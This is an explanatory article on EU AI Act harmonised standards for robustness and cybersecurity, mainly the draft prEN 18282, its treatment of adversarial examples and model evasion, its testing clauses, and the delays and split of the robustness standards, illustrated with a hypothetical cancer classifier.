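A provider may show compliance with Article 15 in any sound way, but following a harmonised standard is the easiest. The European Commission requests such a standard from the European standards bodies, reviews the result and cites it in the Official Journal. A high-risk system that conforms to the cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, as the Commission's revised request restates. An authority that doubts the system's compliance then has to show what is wrong with it.

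The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. For example, a record-keeping standard does not protect a provider if a sticker makes its classifier give a wrong output. Each European standard written for the Act therefore has an Annex ZA that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

The Commission sent its request for AI standards, M/593, to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman. That was a year before the Act was final, and the Commission later amended the request to match the adopted text. CEN and CENELEC develop the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21.

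*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises request M/593 as calling for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures. Where a standard cannot cover every use, it should at least offer a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. A review then checks each draft against the request and the law. One criterion is that the mandatory parts leave no room for arbitrary choices.

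The first standard to complete this route is EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers. On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it had been published. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. It gives no such presumption for Article 15.

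### The draft on cybersecurity

The draft standard that matters most for adversarial examples is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It is meant to support Article 15(5) and applies to high-risk systems, though providers of other systems may use it too. It covers only AI-specific cybersecurity problems and leaves passwords, networks and servers to conventional standards.

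It defines an adversarial example as an "input that includes a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" and that causes "significantly different and unwanted behaviour" in the AI system. Its example is an artificial noise pattern that misleads image recognition.

The definition does not specify a norm or a size for "small". For the cancer classifier, one laboratory could take "small" to mean 1/255 and another 8/255. The definition also does not require an attacker, so an accidental change, such as dust on the lens, would qualify. A note adds that attacks rely on "carefully crafting or selecting" adversarial examples. The word "selecting" is useful because it can cover someone who submits unmodified images until the model misclassifies one.

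The reference to the system's behaviour could affect the score. Suppose attacks make the cancer classifier misread 60% of images and a pathologist catches 95% of those errors. Only 3% of the attacked images then lead to a wrong diagnosis:

0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03

A provider could report 3% as the system's failure rate under attack, although the figure mainly reflects the pathologist's skill. If the hospital later stops checking every image, the failure rate rises towards 60% without any change to the classifier. A test report should give both figures.

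The draft covers larger changes under a separate term, model evasion, which it defines as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. The definition omits the word "small", so a large sticker or a wig can count. Together, the two terms avoid much of the criticism of norm bounds, but a provider that tests only for faint noise would cover just one of them.

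### Risk that remains, and permitted alternatives

The draft's introduction sets out principles for interpreting the rest of the document. According to Principle 4, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. This is more realistic than ETSI EN 304 223's unqualified requirement to withstand attacks, which, taken literally, no known image classifier meets.

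Under Principle 3, a provider can use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in the technical documentation. That makes sense for mathematical proofs, which are infeasible for many large networks. A provider could explain this and submit attack results instead. But a provider could also run a standard PGD test and argue that it has no staff who can design an adaptive attack. An assessor would have to decide whether "not reasonably attainable" refers to the state of the art or to the provider's budget.

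The principle is hard to reconcile with the review criterion that mandatory parts must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Requiring a justification makes the choice visible, but this helps only if the assessor knows enough about attacks to reject a bad justification.

According to its scope, draft standard prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The draft has no normative references, so it makes no other document binding. It takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, but providers do not have to follow that guide. Any binding test method for adversarial attacks therefore has to appear in prEN 18282 itself.

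### Five kinds of measure

The draft's structure follows the Act closely. Providers first determine the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. Clause 10.3, on adversarial attacks or model evasion, then has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The draft defines detection as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, and control as limiting or managing their consequences over time.

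For the cancer classifier, an invented set of measures might look like this:

- **Prevent:** the microscope adds a digital signature to each image, so that nobody can alter the file unnoticed.
- **Detect:** the software checks the signature and flags images that look unlike those from the hospital's microscope.
- **Respond:** a flagged image goes to a pathologist without the classifier's answer.
- **Resolve:** the provider finds out how the attacker got in and closes that route.
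- **Control:** no patient receives treatment on the classifier's answer alone.

None of these measures makes the classifier more robust. Its robust accuracy could be zero and the system might still be well protected, because an attacker has to get past the signature first. That may be the best solution in a hospital, but it would fail for a camera in a public place, where an attacker can change the scene before the camera records and signs the image. There, either the classifier has to resist the change or the system needs another source of information.

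A signature can show that someone has altered a file, but detecting the change from the pixels alone is as hard as robust classification.

### The testing clauses

Standards bodies sell the full draft, but the opening pages and contents list are free. The contents list shows that clause 11 covers verification and testing, with separate headings for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests. In a red-team test, people act as attackers and look for any way into the system. The table below lists the headings that matter most for adversarial examples, and its last column gives the information two laboratories would need to reach the same verdict.

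| Clause | Heading | Needed for a repeatable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5.2 | Identification of relevant adversarial attacks | Whether the test covers faint noise, visible changes or both, and how large they may be |
| 11.5.3 | Test design and execution | The attacks, their settings and the number of images |
| 11.5.4 | Attacker knowledge assumptions | Whether the tester gets the model's parameters and a description of its defences |
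| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria | A pass mark, or a rule for deriving one |

A separate heading for attacker knowledge improves on the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which specifies no assumptions about the attacker, even though these assumptions can determine the result.

The clause on acceptance criteria takes up only part of a page, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for images, speech, text and tables. It could still fit a general rule, such as one requiring the provider to set a maximum rate of harmful outcomes under attack and calculate the classifier's pass mark from that rate, as in the traffic-sign example for DIN SPEC 92001-2.

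On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. Their catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the draft's publication date. As far as public records show, nobody had announced the result by early December 2026. Until publication, the wording can change, and a supplier cannot use the draft to claim conformity with a European standard.

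### Robustness gets its own document

The draft on robustness is much further behind. JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, the second part of its framework for trustworthy AI. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German project record, gives 15 May 2025 as the start date. It describes "high-level horizontal requirements" ("horizontal" means they apply across all sectors) and a method for adapting them to particular users, fields or applications.

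Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists a comment period on the joint text that closed on 6 January 2026. The committee then divided the subject into parts. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded standards project, titles Part 2 "Transparency" on its page *AI trustworthiness framework* and lists accuracy as Part 4. In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization*, a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, named the parts on logging, transparency and human oversight among the committee's major projects, but none on robustness. Part 5, which covers only robustness, followed on 4 August. Its project record at DIN lists no draft.

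The renumbering can mislead buyers. One DIN catalogue entry still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes a document on transparency. Anyone who orders that draft for its robustness tests will probably get the wrong document.

Separating the topics makes each document easier to finish, but the properties depend on each other. The cancer classifier has one set of parameters, and training it against attacks will probably lower its accuracy on ordinary images. Part 4 on accuracy, Part 5 on robustness and prEN 18282 on attacks may soon all apply to it. If the provider could test a different version under each document, the ordinary version could pass the accuracy test and the version trained against attacks could pass the attack test, even if no single version passed both. All three tests should therefore apply to the version the provider sells.

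Different working groups are responsible for the documents on robustness and cybersecurity, so cases that could fall under either document need to be assigned to one group. One such case is a microscope slide that someone has deliberately rotated to the exact angle at which the classifier misses the tumour.

### Faster drafting and later deadlines

The standards were behind schedule before the committee split this subject. They were originally due on 30 April 2025. Two weeks before that deadline, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC expected the work to continue into 2026.

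In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts, already active in the committee, who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards also allowed a draft to be published after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual second vote, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

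By February 2026 the work had accelerated significantly, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). But without a second vote, reviewers have one less chance to stop a weak test. For instance, if the enquiry comments on prEN 18282 lead to a new acceptance rule, the national bodies might not vote on that rule before it becomes part of the standard.

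*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products. According to Mondaq's update, the postponement allows time for the necessary standards and support measures.

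A rough calculation shows how tight the first date remains for robustness. EN 18286 received its citation 76 days after CEN and CENELEC announced its publication. The planned interval between enquiry and publication for prEN 18282 is 250 days. At the same pace, a robustness draft would need

250 + 76 = 326 days

from the start of its enquiry to its citation. To meet the date of 2 December 2027, the enquiry would have to begin around 10 January 2027, and there was still no listed draft a month before that. The cybersecurity standard could be ready in time, with a citation in late March 2027 if the plan holds. For the cancer classifier, whose duties begin in August 2028, a robustness enquiry could start as late as September 2027.

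A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although the position of public authorities is less clear. This could discourage providers from hardening older systems. If retraining a classifier against attacks counted as a significant change, the provider would take on the full set of duties it could otherwise avoid.

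### Guidance for the meantime

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published an introductory guide to the Act's robustness requirement, with practical recommendations for providers preparing to comply. The guide has no legal force, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. AESIA intends it to serve until harmonised standards are approved and plans to update it regularly, including for the Digital Omnibus.

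Advice based on drafts can date quickly. AESIA's guide singled out prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness", as the technical reference to watch, but since the committee's reorganisation that number has belonged to the document on transparency. Part 5 is now the one to follow for robustness, along with prEN 18282 for adversarial examples.

For now, a provider's safest course is to keep evidence that would be useful under any later standard. The maker of the cancer classifier could record the exact version tested, the attacks and their settings, the perturbation budget, the results on ordinary images and the altered images that caused errors. If the final standard requires a stronger attack, a laboratory can run it without repeating everything else.

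### Public scrutiny of private drafting

Much of what Article 15 requires in practice will depend on the harmonised standards, which private organisations write. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not done enough to make the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive and accountable.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, meaningfully reviewing the standards' substance, and trying to involve more civil-society groups. But Anjinho stressed that transparency matters in any procedure that shapes how EU law works in practice, and suggested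 ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised these suggestions.

Open access to draft standards has a technical benefit as well as a democratic one. Researchers found the flaws in thirteen published defences because they could study how each defence worked and how its developers had tested it. The people best able to spot a weak attack procedure in prEN 18282 may not sit on a standards committee or buy its drafts. Tamponi and colleagues point out that researchers often use definitions of robustness other than those in the standards, because copyright restricts access to the standards. Free access to the testing clauses during the enquiry would let researchers check them before they gain legal effect.

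Publishing the test method would do little to help attackers, because attack algorithms such as PGD are already public. A defence that works only while its test is secret would also violate Kerckhoffs' principle. The images used to test a particular product can stay secret so that the developer cannot train on them.

### Layered standards

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that any single document for all sectors can make robustness testable. They object that a simple definition of robustness, that small changes in the input cause small changes in the output, doesn't specify which changes are small or which output matters. A usable requirement has to state both the aspect of performance that should stay stable (the "robustness of what") and the changes that the system must withstand (the "robustness to what").

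A single accuracy figure treats false positives and false negatives alike, even though one may matter more than the other. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, it is better to exclude some harmless videos than to let a harmful one through. A shop might tolerate false alarms from a shoplifting detector if it catches most thieves.

AUROC, a common measure in medicine, can also hide the damage from an attack. It is the probability that a classifier gives a random diseased sample a higher score than a random healthy one. For example, a system that reports cancer above 0.5 might score two diseased samples at 0.7 and 0.6 and two healthy ones at 0.4 and 0.3. If an attack lowers every score by 0.25, the diseased samples still score higher than the healthy ones, so AUROC stays at 1, its maximum. But the diseased samples now score 0.45 and 0.35, below the threshold, so the system misses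 both cancers. A robustness test for this system should measure missed cancers at the threshold the hospital uses.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. The first, on kidney cancer, used six attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, at three strengths each. The second trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States, without any attacks.

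The comparison shows how differently researchers test similar systems, but it is weaker evidence that the systems need different tests. The kidney classifier may also have to process images from a new hospital, and someone may also have a reason to falsify a chest X-ray. The choice of tests in the two studies reflects the researchers' interests as well as the dangers. A standard for medical images should therefore require a threat analysis before a provider may leave out either test.

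Their proposal has several layers:

1. Horizontal standards set common principles, terms and minimum evidence.
2. Standards for each domain list the relevant changes and link them to stages of a system's life.
3. A repository collects current test methods, benchmarks and experience. The European standards bodies maintain it, and providers can propose additions.
4. Regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise trials under realistic conditions, check what benchmarks miss.

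The repository addresses the problem that attacks improve faster than standards. A new attack could appear there within weeks, while a revised standard takes years. However, the repository's contents would only be informative, so a provider that used the new attack would get no more legal protection than one that used an older attack from the cited standard, and could get a worse score. Providers would also have a conflict of interest if they proposed the methods for testing their own products. Outside researchers should be able to add attacks too, and the standard should require providers to consider any that have appeared since the last test.

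### The case for common process rules

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) favours a small number of horizontal standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes standards more efficient to develop and maintain. But the JRC also wants the horizontal rules to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses, which they consider hardly feasible.

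The committee's workload supports the JRC's caution. JTC 21 already had 35 standards under development in July 2026. If each of the Act's eight areas of high-risk use needed separate robustness standards for images, text and tables, the committee would have 24 more to write, and it has not yet produced a separate draft of any of them. A general standard would give providers more guidance than a sector standard that does not exist.

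Process rules also stay useful for longer than fixed tests. A requirement to "analyse the threats, test with the strongest known attacks and justify the pass mark" will still make sense in five years, when "Run AutoAttack at 4/255" may be a weak test. Under a fixed test, developers have an incentive to improve the score at the expense of other kinds of robustness. A common process can also cover a new type of system as soon as it appears.

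Two providers can follow the same process rules and still get results that can't be compared, as two carmakers could under DIN SPEC 92001-2. Tamponi and colleagues warn that the freedom these rules allow can lead to superficial compliance.

Organising the detailed rules by type of data would need fewer documents than organising them by sector. JTC 21 is already writing prEN 18281, a standard for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. A companion standard on image attacks could cover hospitals, factories and border posts, and fix the norms, the pixel scale, a few perturbation budgets for reporting results and a minimum set of attacks. Each sector would then add its own threat analysis and pass mark. Two makers of cancer classifiers could still choose different pass marks, but a hospital could compare their results at the same budget.
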